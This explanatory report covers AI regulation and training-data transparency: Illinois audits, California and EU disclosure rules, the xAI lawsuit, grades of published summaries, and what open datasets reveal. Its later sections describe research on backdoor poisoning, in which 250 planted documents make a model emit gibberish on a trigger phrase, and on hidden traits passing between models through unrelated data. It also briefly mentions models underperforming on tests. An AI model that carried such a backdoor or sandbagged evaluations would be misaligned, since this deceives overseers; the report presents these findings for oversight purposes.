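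The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. This is a clear improvement on voluntary access. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The provision covers "materials" but doesn't mention interviews, queries to the model or access to its weights. An auditor could argue that some of these are necessary, for example to check a reported test result, but a company that wants to allow only documents could dispute this.

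A developer covered by the Act cannot withdraw from its audit without saying so, as companies could in METR's study of four developers. Its auditor must also assess its internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. But the audit would not necessarily examine how the developer divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, a check that Anthropic dropped during METR's eleven weeks of work. The auditor would have a clear duty to examine this only if the developer's framework or public statements had mentioned it.

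#### What the public and the state will see

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied. If there were material deviations, it must describe and explain them and recommend improvements. It must also describe the method and the information reviewed, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may appear well after January 2028.

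The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. The auditor has no express right to tell readers whether the conclusions depend on the redacted parts, a right that METR had negotiated by November 2026. Even the state's emergency management agency and attorney general are entitled under the Act only to a redacted report. Readers and officials could therefore face much the same problem as readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic, even though the audit is compulsory.

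Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can be penalized for skipping the audit, failing to publish a required document, or breaking its own framework, among other things. For any company large enough to be covered, the first fine would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue. A published finding that a company broke its own safety rules may cost it more than the fine, through lost customers or lawsuits under other laws, though the Act gives injured people no right to sue.

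### Capable models below the compute threshold

A threshold of 10^26 operations would miss many capable models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic states that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than this, including some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic counts operations the way the Act does, those models are not "frontier models" in Illinois.

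A company that trains a capable model below the Act's computing threshold may still be subject to the Act. If it has trained even one other model above the threshold, it is a frontier developer, and it must have an audit if its revenue is high enough. But its framework has to cover only its frontier models, and it has to publish a report only when it releases one of them. A more capable model trained with less computing could fall outside both the framework and the reporting requirement. A company whose models all stay below the threshold would not need an audit, however capable the models were.

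The legislature closed one loophole by counting the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot lower a model's total by splitting its training into stages. But the definition does not mention the computing used to train a teacher model or to generate synthetic data. A company could therefore use a lot of computing to train one model, use that model's outputs to train a second with less, and argue that only the second round of training counts towards the second model's total.

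Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training begins, while experts may disagree about what a finished model can do. A threshold based on test scores would track risk more closely, but a company could tune its model to the tests or make it underperform on them. The EU combines both. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and lets the European Commission designate models below that line because of their capabilities or reach. The EU's rules would probably catch many of the models that Illinois misses, but they would also cover some that are no longer near the frontier.

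### How the other laws compare

| Law | Whom it covers | Must an outsider check? | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Yes, every year, for compliance with the Act's framework and reporting rules | In force from January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Same thresholds for its main duties | No | In force since January 2026 |
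| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds for its main duties | No | In force from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for listed uses, including hiring | Not for hiring tools; for some biometric systems | Originally August 2026; in 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 for listed uses |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Models above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Not under the Act itself; the voluntary code of practice calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |

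California and New York rely on the developer's own account. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A developer must disclose how it uses outside evaluators but can choose to use very few. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules only if that document requires at least equivalent independent audits. The companies' nonbinding accord with the White House would probably not qualify.

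In the EU, the provider of a hiring tool carries out the "conformity assessment" itself, which makes it a first-party assessment. The company checks its own quality management and technical documents against the law, declares that the system conforms, and attaches the EU's CE mark. An outside body is involved mainly for certain biometric systems, and even there a provider that fully applies recognised technical standards can often assess itself. An employer that sees the mark on a CV-ranking tool can conclude that the vendor has accepted legal responsibility for its claims, but not that anyone independent has tested them.

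The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, but doesn't require an outside evaluator. Companies that sign the code of practice also agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one that has already been assessed or they searched for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception could matter a lot while so few organisations can evaluate frontier models. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's rules on these models. That is far more than Illinois can impose, but the fine is for breaching the Act, not the code, and a developer can decline to sign the code and show compliance in another way.

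## What must developers publish about training data, and what do they publish?

EU law leaves outside evaluation of general-purpose models to a voluntary code, but it requires every developer that offers such a model in the EU to publish a summary of the training data, even if the model is free. The summary must be "sufficiently detailed". According to the AI Act's preamble, it should cover all the data without going into technical detail, so that copyright holders can enforce their rights and developers can keep their trade secrets. California's AB 2013 is a shorter law with a similar aim. Elon Musk's company xAI is asking the courts to block it.

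### The European template

Developers have to fill in the standard form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). In the first part, a developer gives its contact details, the model's name and release date, and the name of any existing model it modified. It then ticks one of three size ranges for each type of data, such as text, images, audio and video. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one model in that range could have 10,000 times as much training text as another. The developer also describes the types of content and the languages, and gives the month it last collected data.

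The second part covers the sources of the data, and the level of detail depends on the type of source. A developer must name and link to each large public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type, such as text, that it used. It can describe smaller datasets in general terms, though these can still be very large. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text would not have to name a dataset of 300 billion tokens, which is enough for about 3 million novels at 100,000 tokens each.

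For data licensed from rightsholders, the developer has to say only whether it has such licences and whether they cover text, images, audio or video. The Commission reasons that the rightsholders already know about the licences because they signed them. But a freelance journalist may not know that her publisher licensed her articles. The developer has to name private datasets from other sources, such as data brokers, only if their use is already publicly known.

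Developers must give more detail on the form about data they collected from the web themselves. They must name their crawlers (the programs that copy web pages), give the dates of collection, and describe how the crawlers treated paywalls and websites' instructions not to crawl them. They must also list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a large developer and a small company each used content from 2 million domains, the large developer would list 200,000 and the small company 1,000. Both lists would probably include major newspapers but not a novelist's personal website.

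*EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) points out that the rule doesn't make clear whether developers should rank domains separately for each type of content or all together, or how they should measure size. If a developer ranked them together by file size, video sites could push most news sites off the list. The form's only guidance is that the list should be representative across types of content.

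The domain list also leaves out web pages that somebody else collected. Many developers use Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that counts as a public dataset. A developer can name the archive, link to it and describe in general terms how it selected pages, without listing any domains. A newspaper could then find out whether its articles are in the archive, but not whether the developer filtered them out.

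For user data, the developer answers two yes-or-no questions: whether it trained the model on people's conversations with its AI, and whether it used data from its other products, such as email or social media. If it used data from other products, it says which kinds of products. For synthetic data, it must name any model on the market that generated the data and link to that model's own summary, if there is one, so readers can see what that model was trained on. If the developer used an unreleased model, it must describe that model and, where rightsholders need to know, its training data. A final category covers everything else, including books the developer scanned and examples it paid people to write.

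The third part concerns data processing. EU copyright law generally lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder has opted out. The developer must describe how it respected these opt-outs and which technical signals it recognised. It must also describe how it removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material.

The form does not require a list of individual works or the proportions in which the developer mixed its sources. It also does not cover material that a finished model looks up while answering a question, unless the model learns from that material. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they took content from a particular domain.

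### Dates, older models and new versions

Developers of models released since 2 August 2025 must publish the summary by the day of release. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year it concentrated on helping developers comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can now demand corrections, and an inadequate summary can lead to fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as can other breaches of the rules on general-purpose models.

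Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. They may leave gaps if the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, but must state and justify each gap. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warns that a company could claim this grace period for a new model by presenting it as an update to an old one.

The rules on modified models make this risk more serious. When a developer trains an existing model further, the new summary may cover only the added data, as long as it refers readers to the original model's summary. If the original came out before August 2025, that summary may not exist yet. A vendor that adapts another company's model enough to count as the provider of a new one also reports only the data it added. An employer may therefore have to read two summaries to learn what a CV-ranking tool was trained on,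 and the original model's summary, which is the more important one, may be missing.

A developer that keeps training a model on new data must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a significant difference.

### California's 12 topics

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems and services released to Californians since 1 January 2022, including free ones, and has no exemption for small companies. A developer must publish a new summary before any update that materially changes what the system does or how well it works. The law exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and national defence systems that only a federal body can use.

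*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the topics that a summary must cover. The table compares them with the European form.

| California's topic | Closest question in the EU template |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets and top domains, but not of licensors |
| 2. What the data does for the system | None |
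| 3. Number of data points; developers may give ranges, and estimates for changing datasets | One of three size ranges for each type of content |
| 4. Types of data | General description of content |
| 5. Whether the data includes protected works or is entirely in the public domain | No direct question, though descriptions of some datasets should mention protected works |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Whether it has licences from rightsholders |
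| 7. Whether the data includes personal information | Whether it used user data; descriptions of some datasets should mention personal data |
| 8. Whether the data includes aggregate consumer information | None |
| 9. Whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data | Only how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content |
| 10. When it collected the data, and whether collection continues | Dates of its own crawling; latest collection date for all data |
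| 11. When it first used the data | None |
| 12. Whether it used synthetic data | The same, plus which models generated the data |

California's law covers a few subjects that the EU leaves out, but it doesn't specify how much detail developers must give. OpenAI's California disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It also states that the company began collecting data around 2018. An illustrator whose drawings were online after that date can't tell from the disclosure whether OpenAI used them.

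AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to sue under its general unfair competition law. The state's justice department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the disclosure rule.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The company makes three constitutional claims. It argues that California is violating its freedom of speech by compelling it to describe how it builds its chatbot, Grok, that the state is taking its trade secrets without paying for them, and that the law is too vague to follow.

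The speech claim depends largely on which test the courts apply. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it. According to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), California argues that the law concerns "classic commercial speech" because it only requires facts about a product that help consumers choose between models. American courts allow governments more room to regulate such speech. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes a brief filed in support of the law, argues for a relaxed test because such laws give the public accurate product information that large companies otherwise keep to themselves.

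xAI also argues that AB 2013 regulates speech according to its content, since some kinds of system are exempt, and that it touches on the controversial subject of bias in AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, finds the first argument weak because exemptions for security and defence don't obviously favour any viewpoint. On the second, it notes that the law does not require developers to report on bias. California has given xAI an opening here, though, by telling the court that the summaries help people work out where a system's biases might come from.

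On trade secrets, xAI says its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It says even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that the law calls for high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The law firm Jones Walker thinks the law's application back to 2022 could help xAI, because developers who built systems before the law passed could not have known they would have to disclose anything.

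Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test than the one xAI wanted. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. A company can give a court confidential evidence under seal, so it can prove that it has a secret without revealing it to competitors. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), the judge also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but to get an injunction it needed to show that it was likely to win.

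xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. As of 28 November the court had published no decision, and the law remained in force. The appeal is only about whether xAI should get temporary relief, which would apply to xAI alone. The district court has paused its work on the main constitutional claims until the appeal is over.

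Judge Forrest's question raises a difficulty for both sides. xAI has already published a California disclosure that names broad groups of data, such as public internet data. If that is enough to comply, the law probably doesn't force xAI to reveal any secrets, but consumers don't learn much either. If California requires more, the summaries would be more useful, but xAI's trade secret claim would be stronger. xAI has also published an EU summary for Grok 4.5, and nothing in that document can still be a secret in California.

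### How the published summaries score

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, is the most systematic study of the European summaries. It turns the template into 242 checks. An evaluator scores each check as 1, 0.5 or 0, weighted by importance, and a second person reviews the scores. The checks produce a transparency grade, for whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, for whether people can find, understand and act on the document.

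The two grades can differ a lot. Kolibri-1, from the German company Aleph Alpha, got an A+ for transparency but a C+ for usefulness. The Polish model Bielik lost marks because its summary referred readers to research papers for details of its public data.

In January 2026 the researchers found only five documents to grade. None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, although the duty had applied to new models for more than five months. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that companies were delaying, each waiting for another to publish the first full summary. By 7 August, just after enforcement began, the total had reached 39, with another 20 apparently missing, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed,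 20 still missing* (2026). The prospect of fines seems to have led companies to publish more summaries in a few months than the legal duty had on its own.

By December the lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. The table gives a selection from AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, where A+ is the best grade and F the worst.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
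|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Firefly | Adobe | C+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Only seven of the 64 summaries got A+ for usefulness, and all seven came from small companies or public and open research projects. Every graded summary from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got D+. That is a poor result for some of the world's best-funded AI companies, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. A project that trains on public datasets can easily link to them, while a company that crawls the web and buys private data has more to describe and takes a greater risk by disclosing it.

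The lab also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which it found none. They include GPT-5.6 Sol, Sora 2, Claude Opus 4.6 and 14 Google models. The lab calls this list preliminary, and some summaries may exist where it didn't look. Under the template, developers should publish the summary prominently on their website and wherever they distribute the model, but the researchers still had to try search engines, code repositories, legal pages and technical reports. *Recommendations* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) proposes that the AI Office host all the summaries in one place.

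A developer can comply with the law and still get a low grade, because the researchers scored the template's optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that volunteer more. A summary can also get a high grade without telling readers much. Bria AI reported that it trained its 3.2 image model only on licensed data. The template requires so little detail about licensed data that the company scored 100% on every section about sources without having to say whose pictures it used. The evaluators also had no access to the training data, so a developer that invented plausible answers could have scored well.

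### Apertus and Phi-4, item by item

The study's transparency scores for each part of the form, given below, show how much two summaries can differ. The researchers recommend the summary for Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, as an example for other developers. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, has the lowest grades of all, so it shows how bad a summary can be, not what is typical of a large company.

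| Part of the form | Apertus | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The document itself | 87% | 87% |
| General information | 75% | 71% |
| Public datasets | 100% | 4% |
| Private datasets | 100% | 54% |
| Crawled data | 100% | 0% |
| User data | 100% | 0% |
| Synthetic and other data | 100% | 9% |
| Data processing | 100% | 52% |

The two documents identify the model about equally well, and almost all of the difference is in what they reveal about the data. The Swiss team filled in every field and marked the ones that did not apply, so some of its perfect scores reflect a clear "no" rather than a detailed list. For example, the researchers found that none of the follow-up questions about crawled data applied to Apertus, apparently because the team had used public datasets instead of crawling websites itself.

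Microsoft's file leaves out whole sections, including the one on user data. Microsoft didn't answer the question about whether it had used public data, and instead wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

Microsoft has a partial defence, because it released Phi-4 before August 2025 and the summary isn't due until August 2027. It also never labelled the file as the document the AI Act requires. The researchers graded the file because its structure resembled the template and because rightsholders looking for a summary would find it. Microsoft's later summaries are better, and several of its 2026 models got C+ for transparency and C for usefulness.

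Suppose a novelist wants to know whether either model learned from her books. The Apertus summary links to the large public datasets behind the model, so she can search them for her name or for a sentence from a novel. If she finds a match, she can name the dataset in a complaint and ask both its maker and the Swiss team about it. She can also read how the team dealt with opt-outs and compare this with any opt-out on her own website. Her search can't settle the question, because the team may have filtered out her text before training, and her books may be in one of the smaller datasets that the template lets developers leave unnamed.

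With the Phi-4 file, she can do little more than write to Microsoft, and the template doesn't oblige Microsoft to answer. The file doesn't include datasets she could search or list any websites that Microsoft's crawlers may have visited. She could sue, but she would start without evidence that Microsoft had used her books.

A better summary from a large developer might still not help her. If the summary's full list of top domains included a site that hosts millions of pirated books, she would learn that the developer took a lot of content from that site, but not whether her novel was part of it. A newspaper would learn more from the list, since most of what appears under its domain is its own work.

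### The AI Office's first requests

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and says that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

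The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but did not say which companies had received them. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. It is less clear how far they concerned the data summaries. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the small Spanish site TIC's en la Web, reports that the requests went to more than 30 developers, and that the copyright questions were aimed especially at companies that had skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office or published no summary. This goes further than what Virkkunen confirmed. The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, also says the Office is investigating whether developers have complied with the duty to publish summaries. None of these accounts mentions a fine or a finding that a particular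 summary was inadequate.

Developers with middling grades can make a reasonable case that they comply. The Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline", and the template requires broad size ranges and general descriptions. A company that answers every mandatory question briefly may well have met its legal duty and still deserve a D+ for usefulness. Developers can't use this defence if they haven't published a summary for a new model, or if their answer avoids the question.

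The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, and it has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. But the Commission has said the Office will not check whether a developer trained a model on a specific work. A novelist who suspects that a summary omits the source of her books will have to find the evidence herself, unless an employee of the developer provides it.

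## What does full access to training data reveal, and what does it leave unknown?

A novelist who suspects that a summary of the training data leaves out her books could look for them if the developer published the data itself. A few developers publish their data, and outsiders searching it for illegal images, unclear licences and leaked test questions have found material that the developers had missed. But even someone who has every training document often can't tell why a model behaves as it does.

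### Searches of open datasets

LAION-5B is a list, compiled by the non-profit LAION, of about 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, each paired with a piece of text. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of it. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched it for child sexual abuse images, mainly by comparing fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from image files. Child protection organisations keep lists of the fingerprints of known abuse images, so researchers can find a match without looking at the picture. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers viewed no abuse images and reported their matches to child protection bodies, which confirmed them where possible.

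The search found 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse, of which outside organisations validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The researchers examined about 32 million entries, or 0.6% of the dataset, and thought they had probably missed many images, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

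LAION withdrew the dataset and compared all of it with a list from Thiel and more than 16 million fingerprints from two child protection organisations. LAION (2024) reports that it removed 2,236 links, about one in 2.6 million. It calls this figure an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. But the bound applies only to images already on the lists. LAION used a type of fingerprint that changes completely if anyone edits the file, so the check could have missed altered copies of known images.

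LAION had filtered the data for such material before releasing it, and concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough. Developers of closed models may have the same problem with images from the web, but outsiders can't check. Openness also helped with personal data. Human Rights Watch reported 399 links that might expose private information about children. LAION could confirm only some of the reports, but it removed the links it found in the dataset.

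Removing a link does not change a model that has already learned from the image. According to the Stanford report, the images probably had some influence on the models, but not necessarily a drastic one, since a model can also combine concepts it learned from other pictures.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) describes an audit for unclear licences in 44 widely used collections, which contain 1,858 text datasets for fine-tuning models. With guidance from legal and AI experts, annotators recorded each dataset's sources, licence and conditions of use. They had to trace each dataset's history because many datasets are built from older ones, which may carry their own conditions. The researchers also released a tool for filtering the datasets by these properties. The audit covered collections that people had assembled deliberately, and the method would be much harder to apply to billions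 of scraped web pages, many of which state no licence.

Several families of language models now come with open training data, including Apertus, the Swiss family whose summary earned top grades, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents the Swiss family as an open and legally compliant model for many languages. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the sources for the main training stage of OLMo 2: filtered web pages, academic papers, mathematical web pages, proofs, Wikipedia and permissively licensed code. The largest version trained on 6 trillion tokens, about one and a half passes through the data.

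Anyone with full access to the training data can count how much text it has in each language, while the EU's form requires only a description of the languages. If the count for a small language is very low, the model may work badly for its speakers, but they would still have to test the model to find out.

### Tracing an answer to matching text

The OLMoTrace tool finds passages in an OLMo model's answer that also appear word for word in the model's training data. It searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in a few seconds (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). The developers prepare an index that lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that starts there. The program can then look up a phrase the way a person might look up a word in a dictionary, by opening it in the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the word, and repeating this with the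 remaining half. About 42 such steps are enough for 4.6 trillion positions.

For each position in the answer, the program finds the longest passage that starts there and also appears in the training data. It keeps the most unusual passages, which tend to be long or contain rare words. For an answer of average length, 458 tokens, it keeps 23 passages. The program then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, choosing at random if there are more, and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer.

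In one example, the model wrote that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and OLMoTrace displayed a web page with the same words. The match proves that the sentence was in the training data, but the model may not have learned the fact from that page. Hundreds of other pages may state the same fact in other words, and the model might have given the same answer even if it had been trained without this one. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of an answer, or even as evidence for it.

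A failed search can mislead too. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after the researchers had renamed some of the variables. It worked well on passages of seven tokens but did much worse than another method on passages longer than 15, because every new name interrupts the match. The novelist could use such a tool to find a sentence copied from her book, but she would probably find nothing if the model had retold her plot in different words.

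### Test questions in the training data

If a model has trained on the questions in a test, its score is a weaker measure of how well it will handle new questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for this problem in Olmo 3, a later model in the same family. They searched a random 1% of the data from pretraining and the middle stage of training, and all the data from the last stage. One dataset for reinforcement learning contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a logic test on which Olmo's developers report results.

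The developers had tried to prevent such leaks. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a tool for removing test questions. The developers used it mainly on data for the middle stage of training because models seem to memorise most near the end of it. They have since fixed the ZebraLogic error.

Reworded questions are harder to remove. Spiesberger and colleagues found that 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a set of programming problems, and every question in MBPP, a simpler programming test, had at least one training item that posed essentially the same problem. None of the filters they tried, which several developers had described, removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

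They then trained models on reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning test, mixed into other data at a realistic rate of four per 10,000 items. Scores rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on MuSR questions that had no duplicate in the training data. The researchers had found no MuSR questions in the parts of Olmo's data they searched, so the experiment shows that leaks can raise scores but doesn't measure how much they inflated Olmo's published ones. Still, readers have reason to be wary of test scores in the system cards of closed models, whose training data they can't search.

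### A few documents can change a model

An inspector cannot safely ignore documents just because they make up a tiny share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, planted documents to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a certain trigger phrase. This worked on every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 250 documents but not with 100.

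The 250 planted documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. For the smallest model, the share was 0.0035%, about 22 times as large, yet the effect was similar. The effect therefore depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the data.

In a corpus the size of OLMo 2's, 250 documents would be about one in 13 million. A reviewer who read a million documents at random would have about an 8% chance of seeing at least one. A summary of the training data wouldn't help, since the EU's form lets developers leave smaller public datasets unnamed. Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem too, because the model behaves normally until somebody enters the trigger.

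Souly and colleagues did not test models as large as today's frontier systems, and gibberish is a fairly harmless result. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. The researchers also designed the documents to have a strong effect, so the result doesn't mean that any 250 web pages could change a model noticeably.

### Traits can pass through unrelated data

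Even a reviewer who read every document could miss a trait that a model picks up from text about something else. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard outputs containing anything except numbers and separators, then train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats, although the word never appeared in its new training data.

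The effect occurs with ordinary sentences as well as numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased sentences, and students trained on the paraphrases became more likely to prefer dolphins. The increase was about 19 percentage points when the sentences were unrelated to dolphins and 18 points when they contradicted that preference. Filtering by content therefore seems insufficient. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the effect in models that handle images as well as text, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student may also pick up traits related to the teacher's.

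Other follow-ups suggest that the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged, but not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the standing instructions given to the student. One student named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50% of its answers when the instructions were the same as in training, but in only 13% when the researchers removed them. However, Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI models that they trained through the company's own service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA explains those results too.

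The teacher and student may also need to be closely related. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a student built on Alibaba's Qwen learned from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats, but named cats no more often than before. However, *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which a dataset of concise answers passed biases between different model families. None of the team's defences could reliably detect the biases in the data. This transfer may be a separate effect, in which the meaning of the text carries some trace of the bias.

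*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that its developers say can find and block hidden traits without making the student worse at its task. They demonstrated the effect in eight new kinds of task, but they too trained their students with LoRA. Inspectors should therefore find out which model wrote the synthetic data and test that model for unwanted traits. The EU already asks developers to identify such models on its form, and their answers may be more useful than the data itself.

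### Training involves more than the corpus

A developer could publish every document and still leave out much of what shaped the model. Of the 4.6 trillion tokens that OLMoTrace searches, only 1.6 billion, or 0.035%, come from the last stage of training. This stage turns a model that continues text into an assistant that answers some questions and refuses others, so its share of the data understates its effect on the model.

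Even the dataset used for reinforcement learning is an incomplete record of what the model learned from. It may contain a mathematics problem and its solution, but the model learns from its own attempts and the scores they receive. If the scoring program rewards confident guesses, the model may learn to guess. An inspector could not tell this from the problems and solutions alone, and would also need the scoring program and preferably a record of the attempts.

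Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that the same data can also have different effects at different stages of training, because its value depends on what the model already knows. Developers normally start with random weights and shuffle the data, so two training runs on identical documents can produce different models. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) note in *MAGIC* that nobody can attribute this difference to the data.

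Some open projects therefore publish much more than their training text. The developers of Pythia, an older family of open models, also released their code and copies of the models saved during training, so Souly and colleagues could restart training halfway through and change what came next. This is a much stronger way to study cause and effect than reading the corpus.

### Estimating what one example did

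The direct way to measure a document's effect on a model is to retrain the model without it and compare the results. Doing this for each document is far too expensive for large models, so researchers use data attribution methods to estimate the effect.

Most of these methods build on influence functions. Every training example has a weight of 1, and removing it means lowering that weight to 0. An example's influence is the rate at which some measure of the model, such as its error on one question, changes with that weight. The predicted effect of removing several examples is the sum of their influences with the sign reversed. If two documents have influences of −0.02 and −0.03 on the error, removing both should raise it by about 0.05.

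This calculation assumes that the effects of individual documents add up. The assumption fails if 50 documents state the same fact, since removing one may change nothing while removing all 50 erases the fact. Influences are also hard to calculate because an example seen early in training affects every later step. Older methods approximate them using the finished model or a few saved copies.

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, calculates each training example's influence on a model's output exactly, by working backwards through the whole training run with the random choices held fixed. They tested it on the fine-tuning of a model with 2 billion parameters, removing random sets of 1% of the examples and retraining. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.97, where 1 is perfect, while older methods did no better than guessing. But explaining each output takes three to five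 times as much computation as the training itself.

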